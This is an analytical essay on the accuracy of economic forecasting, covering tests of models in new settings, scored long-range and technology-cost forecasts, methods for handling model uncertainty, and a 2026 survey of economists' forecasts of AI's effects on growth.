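
### What would refute the estimate by 2034

If the gains came at a steady pace, Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI had raised TFP by less than 0.2% by the end of 2026, two and a half years into the decade. Aghion and Bunel's implies 1.7%. Even the larger effect is hard to detect in national data, because productivity growth changes for many other reasons. By Aghion and Bunel's figures, American labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007 and 1.0% from 2008 to 2017. Both of those changes in annual growth were larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two forecasts.

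Slow productivity growth in the early years is not strong evidence for Acemoglu's estimate either, because many optimists also expect a delay. If firms first spend time and money reorganising, measured productivity can stay flat or fall before large gains arrive. Fortune (2026) quotes Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth accelerated about nine years later.

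By 2034 researchers should be able to test Acemoglu's estimate better by comparing firms and industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little. Suppose that heavy users produce a quarter of national output and that AI has made them 12% more productive. Their gains alone would add about 3% to the economy's productivity, more than four times his upper limit. Since he wrote "no more than" 0.66%, even a well-measured contribution of 2% would refute the estimate. The comparison would still leave out benefits that spread to firms without AI, and if well-run firms adopt AI first, researchers could mistake the effect of good management for an effect of AI.

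Researchers can also check the inputs. If firms are profitably using AI in 15% of all work by 2034 and saving 14% of the cost of that work, the gain is about 2.1%. Acemoglu told The Irish Times (2024) that he would change his mind if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. If firms used AI for that many tasks, the gain would be almost 6% at the cost saving he assumes, so his estimate would be badly wrong long before AI reached that level.

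## Measured accuracy: models moved to new settings and long-range forecasts

Case studies of past forecasts are open to bias because somebody chose the cases. A sceptic will pick reactors, while an enthusiast will pick prices in a prison camp. Some researchers have instead scored whole collections of data sets or old forecasts by one rule. Their scores give a better idea of how often theory fails in a new setting and how quickly forecasts get worse with time, though only for the kinds of forecast that researchers have been able to score.

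### From one group of people to another

The most thorough test of economic models in new settings uses questions about gambles. For example, an experimenter offers people an even chance of $10 or nothing and asks what certain payment they would find equally attractive. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) combines answers to such questions from 44 groups of people, or "subject pools". The data came from 14 earlier papers, one of which reported almost the same experiment in 30 countries.

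They compared two economic theories with two general-purpose algorithms that contain no theory of how people choose. Expected utility theory describes people's dislike of risk with a single number. Cumulative prospect theory uses up to four numbers, and allows for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. A random forest sorts the gambles into small groups using yes-or-no tests of their prizes and odds, predicts the average answer in each group, and then averages the predictions from many such sortings. Kernel regression bases its predictions on the answers to the most similar gambles.

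Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict the answers in another, for all 1,892 possible pairs. The average error in the second pool is the method's transfer error. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided it by the best result anyone could have hoped for:

score = error in the new pool after fitting to the old one / smallest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself

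A score of 1 means the method did as well as if it had already seen the new data, and a score of 2 means its error was twice as large.

| Method | Error within a pool, relative to the random forest | Score in a new pool, 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
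| Kernel regression | about 1.00 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

Within a single pool, the algorithms were slightly more accurate than the theories in 38 of the 44 cases. In a new pool they often did fine, and the random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but its error could be up to 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility theory had the worst fit within pools, so someone choosing a method by its fit to existing data would have ranked it last, but it had the best score at the 95th percentile.

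Andrews and colleagues tested whether flexible algorithms do worse than the theories because they learn quirks of one group that don't apply to the next. They used the 30-country study, in which nearly everyone had faced the same 28 gambles. If that explanation were right, the random forest should have done badly here too. Instead, the gap almost disappeared, and all the methods usually came within roughly a quarter of the best achievable error. When the researchers fitted the methods to one gamble and predicted the answers to another, the theories' advantage was larger than in the main comparison.

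A small example in the paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and value a second gamble, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility theory, fitted to the first answer, predicts a little under $11 for the second. A decision tree fitted to the same answer can only predict $3 again. The real data contain a milder version of this in three of the pools, where every gamble had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. After fitting to one of these pools, the random forest's error elsewhere averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after fitting to any other pool.

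So the theories' advantage was in inferring the value of an unfamiliar gamble from familiar ones. This is encouraging for forecasts about new options and prices, which also involve predicting choices people haven't made from choices they have. But all 44 pools consisted of people answering questions about money in an experiment. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that economic models also come close to the best achievable accuracy in several other laboratory tasks, such as predicting how often players cooperate in a repeated game. However, economists designed many of those tasks to study the behaviour that the models describe.

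### What counts as a similar setting

Andrews and colleagues proved that, for a new pair of pools, the score has at least an 86% chance of falling within the range in the table. The proof assumes that the new pool comes from the same process as the old ones. The new pool may turn out to be unusual, but the analyst must have no reason beforehand to expect it to differ in a particular way. The assumption fails if the pools follow a trend over time, for instance.

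They also worked out how the guarantee changes if the new setting comes from a different process. Let Γ be the largest factor by which any set of data could be more or less likely in the new setting than in the old ones. The analyst has to widen the range to allow for the worst case, and even then the guarantee weakens as Γ grows. With 44 pools, it falls from 86% to 81% if Γ is 2, to 56% if it is 5 and to 27% if it is 10. A technology that nobody has used can produce data that would have been impossible before, such as wages for workers who copy themselves. No value of Γ covers such data, so the guarantee no longer holds.

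Forecasts of the effects of a new policy or service run into the same difficulty. In a 2023 version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues mention the forecast of demand for BART and say that data from before and after such a change are unlikely to meet their assumption. The method could still work with many pairs of before-and-after data sets, because the errors in past pairs would indicate the likely error in a new one. Andrews and colleagues also suggest this in the 2025 version, but note that enough pairs would be hard to find.

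### Structural models tested on a new policy

Economists do have a few individual before-and-after pairs. The best known comes from Mexico, where in 1997 the government started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. To evaluate it, officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to go without at first. Families received an average of $55 a month, about a quarter of their income, and more than three-quarters of the money was for schooling.

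Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the programme's effect using only families that had not received any money. Nobody in their data had ever been paid to attend school, so they used children's wages to estimate how parents would respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a boy could earn 60 pesos a week. Without a grant, his parents give up 60 pesos by sending him to school. With a school grant of 20 pesos, they give up only 40, because on top of their own income they have 20 pesos if he studies and 60 if he works. Parents who have 20 pesos more income and whose son could earn only 40 face the same choice without a grant. Wages and incomes differed between villages and families, so the data already included parents like these.

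In the full model, which was much more complicated, couples decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children will study, work or stay at home, taking into account the effects on later years. The model fitted the existing data well but not perfectly. Attendance dropped by 9.2% between the ages of 11 and 12 for boys and by 7.3% for girls, while the model gave 11.8% and 9.4%. It also overestimated the wages of working girls by 28%. Todd and Wolpin then added the grants to the parents' budgets, solved the model again and compared the result with the experiment. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006) reports that the predicted effects were close to the measured ones.

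This is good evidence that a structural model can predict the response to an institution that the people in its data had never encountered. But it covers only one programme, and other researchers had already published estimates of that programme's effects when Todd and Wolpin made their predictions. The effects were also modest. Paul Schultz had found that secondary-school enrolment rose by 7 to 9 percentage points for girls and by 3.5 to 6 points for boys, so an error of two or three points would be a large share of the effect for boys. The method also assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago allowed the two to differ in their model of the programme, but to do so they needed data from families that had already received the grants.

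Earlier tests had mixed results. In 1992 Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise used data from one company to predict how many older workers would leave when it offered them a bonus to retire. Their structural model was more accurate than a purely statistical one. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of career choice to young men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their occupations up to the age of 44. Its forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model's for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs. In the income-support experiments of the 1970s, people changed their working hours somewhat less in response to taxes than estimates from non-experimental data implied.

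Such tests are rare. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the idea of predicting a randomised experiment from its control group to a 1985 study of housing subsidies by Wise. Todd and Wolpin know of no follow-up before their own work on Mexico. Published successes may also be easier to find than failures, because an economist whose model misses badly can revise it before anyone else sees it. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* adds that setting data aside to test a model has a weak statistical basis, since a researcher who could weigh every possible model properly would learn more by using all the data. The main reason to set some aside is that, in practice, researchers try many versions of a model and keep the one that fits.

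Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, raises the more basic doubt that truly structural models may not exist. Todd and Wolpin's parameters held when a school grant was introduced, but this doesn't show that they would hold if a technology made child labour worthless.

### Accurate totals and wrong responses

A model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be useless for judging the effects of a change. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) compares several ways of predicting how much fuel cargo ships burn in a year. The standard engineering formula's predictions were 6.5% too high for ships carrying dry bulk goods such as grain and ore. Models fitted to the data, including machine-learning models, came within a few per cent.

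Kasahara and colleagues then used each model to predict what would happen if ships slowed down. In the engineering formula, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. At 90% of its usual speed, a ship needs 73% of the power for 11% longer, so it burns about 19% less fuel on the same voyage. The machine-learning models predicted almost no saving. After they included the cost of longer voyages, the formula implied that slowing down was worthwhile, but the machine-learning models implied that it was not. A less flexible regression, which had one of the most accurate totals, also implied that slowing down was not worthwhile.

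The 19% saving used for comparison here is itself a prediction from the cube rule, because nobody made these ships slow down in an experiment. The true saving may be smaller, since a study of tankers found that the rule holds near the speed a ship is designed for and is weaker at the lower speeds ships usually sail at. Still, models that agree about the total but disagree about the response to a change in speed can't all be right, and their accuracy on past totals doesn't show which of them to believe. Lucas made much the same point about the large forecasting models of the 1970s.

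### How well economists predict experiments

Economists also make predictions without a formal model, and Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested such predictions in a 2018 study. They paid people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the incentive. For example, some earned a few cents for their score, while others earned money for a charity or heard how well other people had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics the results of three of these treatments and asked them to predict the results of 15 others.

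The average of the academics' forecasts was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and widely cited academics did no better than the rest. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the treatments by effectiveness just as well.

DellaVigna and Pope also fitted a simple model of effort to the three results they had shown, for pay of 0, 1 and 10 cents per 100 points. It predicted the average score at 4 cents to within about 1%. Since 4 cents lies between two rates they had already tried, the model was interpolating rather than predicting beyond the range of its data.

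Predictions about the real world may rely on published results that overstate the effect. In 2022 DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared 26 trials of "nudges" (small changes such as a reworded letter) from academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government teams. The nudges in the journals increased take-up of a service or programme by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and those of the government teams by 1.4. A forecast for the government trials based on the journal average would therefore have been about six times too high. But they attribute much of the gap to journals' tendency to publish striking results, so nudges did not necessarily become less effective when governments used them.

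The economists who forecast AI's effect on growth in a 2026 survey will wait years for their scores.

### Grading the futurists

Forecasts made decades ago can now be checked. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had judges grade the list, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The share was about 80% for computers and communications and below half for everything else. Albright attributed the difference to decades of steady improvement in the cost and performance of computing, which let forecasters extend the trend and ask what it would make possible.

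If "very likely" meant a probability of 90%, about 90 of the 100 should have happened, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But many of the items are too vague to grade. The first is "multiple applications" of lasers for a long series of purposes, which could hardly have counted as wrong by 2000. Clear predictions, such as artificial moons to light large areas at night, are easier to get wrong, so a forecaster can raise the score by being vague. Nobody knows, either, how many of the 100 an ordinary reader of science magazines would have got right in 1967. The list is also mostly about what engineers would build, so it tests premises but hardly tests the economic deductions that might follow from them.

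The choice of grader matters as well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a book published in 1999. He later judged that 86% of the ones for 2009 had come true. Stuart Armstrong, whose examples of deposed child kings came up in the dispute over AI agents, recruited volunteers to grade them instead:

| Predictions from 1999 | True or weakly true, according to the volunteers |
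| --- | --- |
| For 2009 | 42% |
| For 2019 | about 24% |

This is a rare comparison of the same forecaster at two horizons, and the share of correct predictions fell by almost half in the second decade. The predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder, so the longer horizon may not explain all of the drop. Some predictions failed only because they were too early. A prediction for 2019 that comes true in 2026 counts as a failure on this scale, although it might have been very useful to an investor or a government.

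In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, because the foundation wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Forecasters seldom stated their claims precisely or gave probabilities, and the facts needed to check the claims are often hard to find. There is usually no simple rival forecast to compare them with, and many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. The record is therefore too poor to support confident claims that long-range forecasting works or that it doesn't, including the popular claim that nobody can predict anything a decade ahead.

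### Political forecasts over 5 to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting forecasts himself, asking clear questions that experts answered with probabilities. In a study published in 2005, he scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead.

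Tetlock and colleagues found a more hopeful result in 2023, when they scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They had chosen subjects that change slowly: which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even over shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

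Forecasters can easily score well on subjects that change slowly. If 2% of borders change in 25 years, anyone who always predicts "no change" will be right 98% of the time, so comparing specialists with generalists is more informative than the raw score. If experts in a subject can't beat well-informed outsiders on five-year forecasts, there is little reason to trust their 25-year ones. Forecasts of explosive growth predict rapid change, so the better of the two results is a poor guide to their accuracy.

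### What technologies will cost

Forecasts of cost are easier to score because they come with numbers and someone usually records the price. They also matter a great deal because a wrong cost can ruin an otherwise sound forecast, as it did for nuclear power. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, including solar panels and wind turbines, with forecasts that extended past cost trends, either over time or as total production grew. They checked forecasts made at various times in the past against actual costs in 2019.

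The trend models came much closer than the experts, but nearly all the forecasts by either method underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues think government support and market changes had sped up progress beyond what the earlier data could show. Larger economic models did no better on solar power. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

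These errors are in the opposite direction from those for reactors, so a forecaster can't correct for both by always adjusting the same way. Solar panels are small, and factories make millions of nearly identical ones, so experience with one batch helps with the next. A better rule might be to ask whether a new technology is more like solar panels or reactors, but that takes judgment, and the people judging will often have a financial interest in one answer.

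Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how fast the errors of trend forecasts should grow. Suppose that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. A forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up over the years ahead, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from a limited number of past years, so any mistake in it also grows with time. Measured on a logarithmic scale:

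typical error = size of a yearly shock × √(years ahead + (years ahead)² / years of past data)

If a typical yearly shock is 0.15, or about 15%, the forecast will typically be too high or too low by these factors:

| Years ahead | With 15 years of past data | With 5 years of past data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on historical data for 53 technologies by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with time roughly as the theory predicts, once they allowed for runs of good and bad years. A cost that falls by 10% a year drops to about an eighth of its original level in 20 years, so even with an error by a factor of 2.8 over that period, a forecaster would still know that the technology was going to be much cheaper.

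As the years of past data approach zero, the formula's second term grows without limit, so the formula gives no usable range for a technology with no record. A forecaster can use the trend of a similar technology instead, but then the error depends mainly on whether the two technologies are in fact similar.

### Where there is nothing to score

The scores support trusting theory a fair amount when familiar kinds of people face a new option or price, and somewhat when they face a new institution like the Mexican grants. They don't give comparable support to forecasts about new kinds of agent or new methods of production. The experiments with rats and language models tested how those agents behave, but nobody has a collection of past forecasts about economies run by them.

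Even a short list of comparable cases would help in judging how large a new forecast's error might be. If the new forecast is no different in kind from nine old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so the chance that it is the largest is one in ten. With four old cases, the chance is one in five. There are no old cases of economies in which machines do all the work, so this reasoning puts no limit on the error of a forecast about them.

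A forecaster could use the growth spurts at the beginnings of farming and industry as past cases, but there are only two of them. If somebody had forecast both in advance, the chance that a new forecast would miss by more than both earlier ones would be one in three. Nobody forecast them, so there are no past errors to compare.

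## How to set a level of confidence

A forecaster with no past errors to consult still has to decide how far to believe a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

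Ord and colleagues were writing about disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They add that correcting for possible flaws hardly matters when the calculated probability is moderate and flaws are rare. Flaws are common in economic forecasts about new technologies, so the correction can matter a great deal.

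Suppose a model says there is a 90% chance that a new technology will halve wages in some occupation. An economist thinks there is a 40% chance that the model applies, and that otherwise wages would halve in 5% of cases. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 39%. Other values give very different answers:

| Chance that the model applies | 5% chance of the event if it doesn't | 30% chance of the event if it doesn't |
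| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 40% | 39% | 54% |
| 80% | 73% | 78% |

The theory supplies only the 90%. Improving the model until it gives 99% would raise the answer from 39% to just 43%. The 5%, which is the chance that wages halve if the technology arrives and the model is wrong about it, is harder to estimate than it looks. It may be well above the rate at which wages halve in ordinary times, because a model that is wrong about the mechanism can still be right about the direction.

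Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by looking separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the theory of the time didn't include radioactivity. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they predicted. Calculation errors are common too, as in the estimate of AI's effect that confused a rise in productivity with a share of time saved. If an economist gives the theory an 85% chance of being adequate, the model 50% and the calculation 95%, multiplying these gives the argument about a 40% chance of being sound.

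"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the question. A model of commuters may be adequate for predicting that most people will keep driving but not for predicting how many will walk to the station, so each use needs its own level of confidence.

All these figures are judgments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing the risks of AI, accepts that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but argues that people have to use them when they can't avoid a choice. That is a good reason to give a number, but not to trust it very far. Someone who reports 39% should also say that other defensible inputs give anything from 14% to 78%.

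### Long chains of assumptions

Another way to estimate the chance that an argument is sound is to list its assumptions and multiply their probabilities. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 35%. People easily overlook this because a detailed story seems plausible when each step does. Ord and colleagues examined a safety argument of about 30 steps that put the yearly risk from an American accelerator below two in a billion. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

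Multiplying the chances of each step can also give a probability that is much too low. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived the early stages is probably stronger than forecasters first thought, so each stage should get a higher chance than the one before. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product is 13%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Few people like to give any step a 98% chance, so a critic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

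A list of assumptions also covers only one way the result could come about. Suppose that Hanson's forecast of very low wages needs five assumptions about brain emulation, each 70% likely. The chance that all five hold is about 17%. If ordinary AI has an independent 20% chance of lowering wages as far, the chance of very low wages rises to about 33%. Some assumptions only make the mathematics easier, and the result would hold without them, so their probabilities don't belong in the product.

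Several arguments for the same conclusion can support one another in this way. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider, a newer accelerator near Geneva, argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is under 1%. But if all three rest on one premise with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all fail is at least 10%. The two main derivations of explosive growth both rest on the premise that machines can take over all the work that matters.

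### Averaging over rival models

When several models are plausible, a forecaster can take a weighted average of their predictions. The usual statistical method gives more weight to models under which the past data were more likely. This works well if some models fit the past better than others. But models of a new technology often fit the past equally well and differ only in their predictions about the future, in which case the weights stay where the forecaster first set them.

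Giving each model equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a separate model. Before 2008 an economist could have collected a dozen New Keynesian models and found that they made similar predictions about the effects of promises about interest rates far in the future. This would have been poor evidence for the predictions, since nearly all the models made the same assumption about how households borrow.

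It also matters what the forecaster averages. Suppose one model predicts growth of 2.5% a year for 20 years and another predicts 30%, and the forecaster gives the second a weight of 10%. The average growth rate is 5.25%, which would make output 2.8 times as large. But output would be 1.6 times as large under the first model and 190 times as large under the second, and the weighted average of those figures is about 20 times. Neither average describes a future that is likely under either model. It is more useful to report both predictions with their weights.

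### Ranges instead of single numbers

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that much of this precision is unjustified. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He rejects Milton Friedman's advice to choose one hypothesis among those that fit the evidence, even if the choice is partly arbitrary, because Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose only one.

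Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010 it told Congress that a major health-care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no margin of error. For the following decade it gave only a "broad range" for the reduction, from a quarter to a half of one per cent of national income. Manski points out that the first ten years were uncertain too. Officials often leave out uncertainty because their readers don't want it. In a story Manski thinks may be apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson asked for a single number instead.

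Manski would begin with what the data show without any assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges confine 20 of 100 young offenders, of whom 10 reoffend, and send the other 80 to treatment without confinement, of whom 48 reoffend. If judges had confined everyone, the first 10 would still have reoffended, but nobody knows what the other 80 would have done, so the total could be anywhere from 10 to 90. If they had confined nobody, it would be between 48 and 68. The ranges overlap, so the data alone can't show which policy is better.

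Manski and Daniel Nagin analyzed records from Utah under two assumptions about how judges sentence offenders. If judges choose the sentence that makes each offender least likely to reoffend, the records suggest that confining everyone would lead to more crime than confining nobody. If judges confine the highest-risk offenders, the records suggest the opposite. Presenting both results lets readers see that the dispute is about how judges behave.

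Without assumptions, the range for a technology that doesn't exist yet always runs from 0 to 100%, because nobody has lived with it. Adding assumptions one at a time is still informative. For example, dropping Acemoglu's assumption about labour savings raises his upper limit for AI's effect on productivity from 0.66% to about 2.5%. Also dropping his assumption about how many exposed tasks firms will automate raises it to about 12%. If AI might learn to do other tasks too, there is no useful limit.

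Manski also criticises "wishful extrapolation", in which researchers assume without much reason that a new situation will resemble the one they studied. A trial that vaccinates a tiny share of a population can show whether the vaccine protects the people who get it, but not how far the disease would spread if half the population were vaccinated. An experiment that gives AI to some call-centre workers has a similar limitation, because when every firm adopts AI, prices and wages change too.

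A range can be too wide to help. A finance minister who hears "between zero and 12%" still has to decide how much to borrow, and in practice will pick a number in that range. Manski concedes that the available evidence cannot refute the view that officials do better with one false but simple number. His later paper *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* argues that false precision has some appeal in limited contexts at most. Ranges without probabilities are also hard to score afterwards, and economists whose predictions are never scored have little chance to learn from them.

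### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

Some analysts would rather judge plans than forecasts. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts run a plan through a large number of scenarios, look for those in which it does badly, and then revise it. They don't have to agree on probabilities first. A small invented example shows the idea, with each plan's profit or loss in millions of dollars:

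| Plan | Demand for power stays flat | Demand grows | Demand booms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large power station | −60 | 20 | 100 |
| Small station with room to expand | −10 | 30 | 60 |
| No station | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manski's minimum rule is never to choose a plan if another one does better in every scenario. That rules out none of the plans in the table, so the utility needs another rule. If it wants the best worst case, it builds nothing. If it wants to minimise its largest possible regret, the gap between what it earns and what the best plan would have earned, it builds the small station. Its largest regret is then $40 million, compared with $60 million for the large station and $100 million for building nothing.

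The objection is that the choice of scenarios works like a set of hidden probabilities. Suppose an analyst adds an extreme boom in which the large station earns $300 million and the small one $120 million. The small station's largest regret is now $180 million, so the same rule favours the large station, however unlikely the extreme boom is. The analyst can either leave the boom out, which treats it as impossible, or include it and give it as much influence as any other scenario.

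Analysts can reduce this problem by working backwards from the decision. In the three original scenarios, if flat demand and ordinary growth are equally likely, the large station has the higher average profit only when the chance of a boom exceeds about 43%. The utility still has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, but it doesn't need an exact probability.

### A survey of economists about AI

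In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what people expect of AI from what they expect it to do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

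The participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, condenses years of research into months or days, and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive. An ability counted only if AI was about as cheap and reliable as a human professional, but the scenarios did not specify how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

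Participants then forecast the American economy, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | Yearly growth 2045–49, overall | Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | Adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
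| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

About 62% of adults were in the labour force at the time. Karger and colleagues say that AI accounts for roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs, and that an ageing population accounts for much of the rest.

They also worked out where the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 came from:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
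| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists therefore disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Tom Cunningham had reviewed published forecasts in 2025 and concluded the opposite. Karger and colleagues admit that two people could picture different things when they read the rapid scenario, so part of the 16.1% may be disagreement about the technology. They think this effect is small because the written explanations suggest that most participants understood the scenarios similarly.

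The 0.3% is also partly due to the modest growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If it adds 27 points, as explosive-growth models suggest it could, the same change raises the forecast by 3.5 points. The 0.3% describes these economists well, but it would not hold for a group that took explosive growth seriously.

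### Whether 3.5% is knowledge or anchoring

The median economist expects AI that outdoes people at most tasks to bring slower growth than the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973, when the American economy grew by about 4.1% a year. However, the population also grew faster then.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, the economists based their forecast on the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and on the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. These are facts about how economies absorb technology, which economists study. The superforecasters, who have better forecasting records than most experts, arrived at a similar figure of 4%.

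The participants may also have stayed too close to familiar numbers, which psychologists call anchoring. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the low forecasts. Also, if slow adoption is what holds growth back, it should matter much less 15 or 20 years after the technology arrives. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 24% in 2030, yet their growth forecast rose oddly little, from 3.3% for 2025–29 to 3.5% for 2045–49. But the survey asked only about those two periods, so an economist could have expected a boom in the 2030s that was over by 2045.

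Delays in adoption seem to explain the forecast for 2025–29 well, but the one for 2045–49 poorly. Anchoring probably influenced the later forecast more. Researchers could test this by hiding the historical chart from half of the participants, or by asking how large the economy will be instead of how fast it will grow. If economists who can't see the chart give much higher forecasts, the 3.5% reflects the survey's design as much as their knowledge.

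The median figure also does not show how unsure the economists were. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be above 7%. Multiplying this by the 14% probability of rapid progress gives 1.4%, which understates the overall chance of such growth because it again counts only one route. AI that falls short of the rapid scenario in 2030 could still reach it by 2035.
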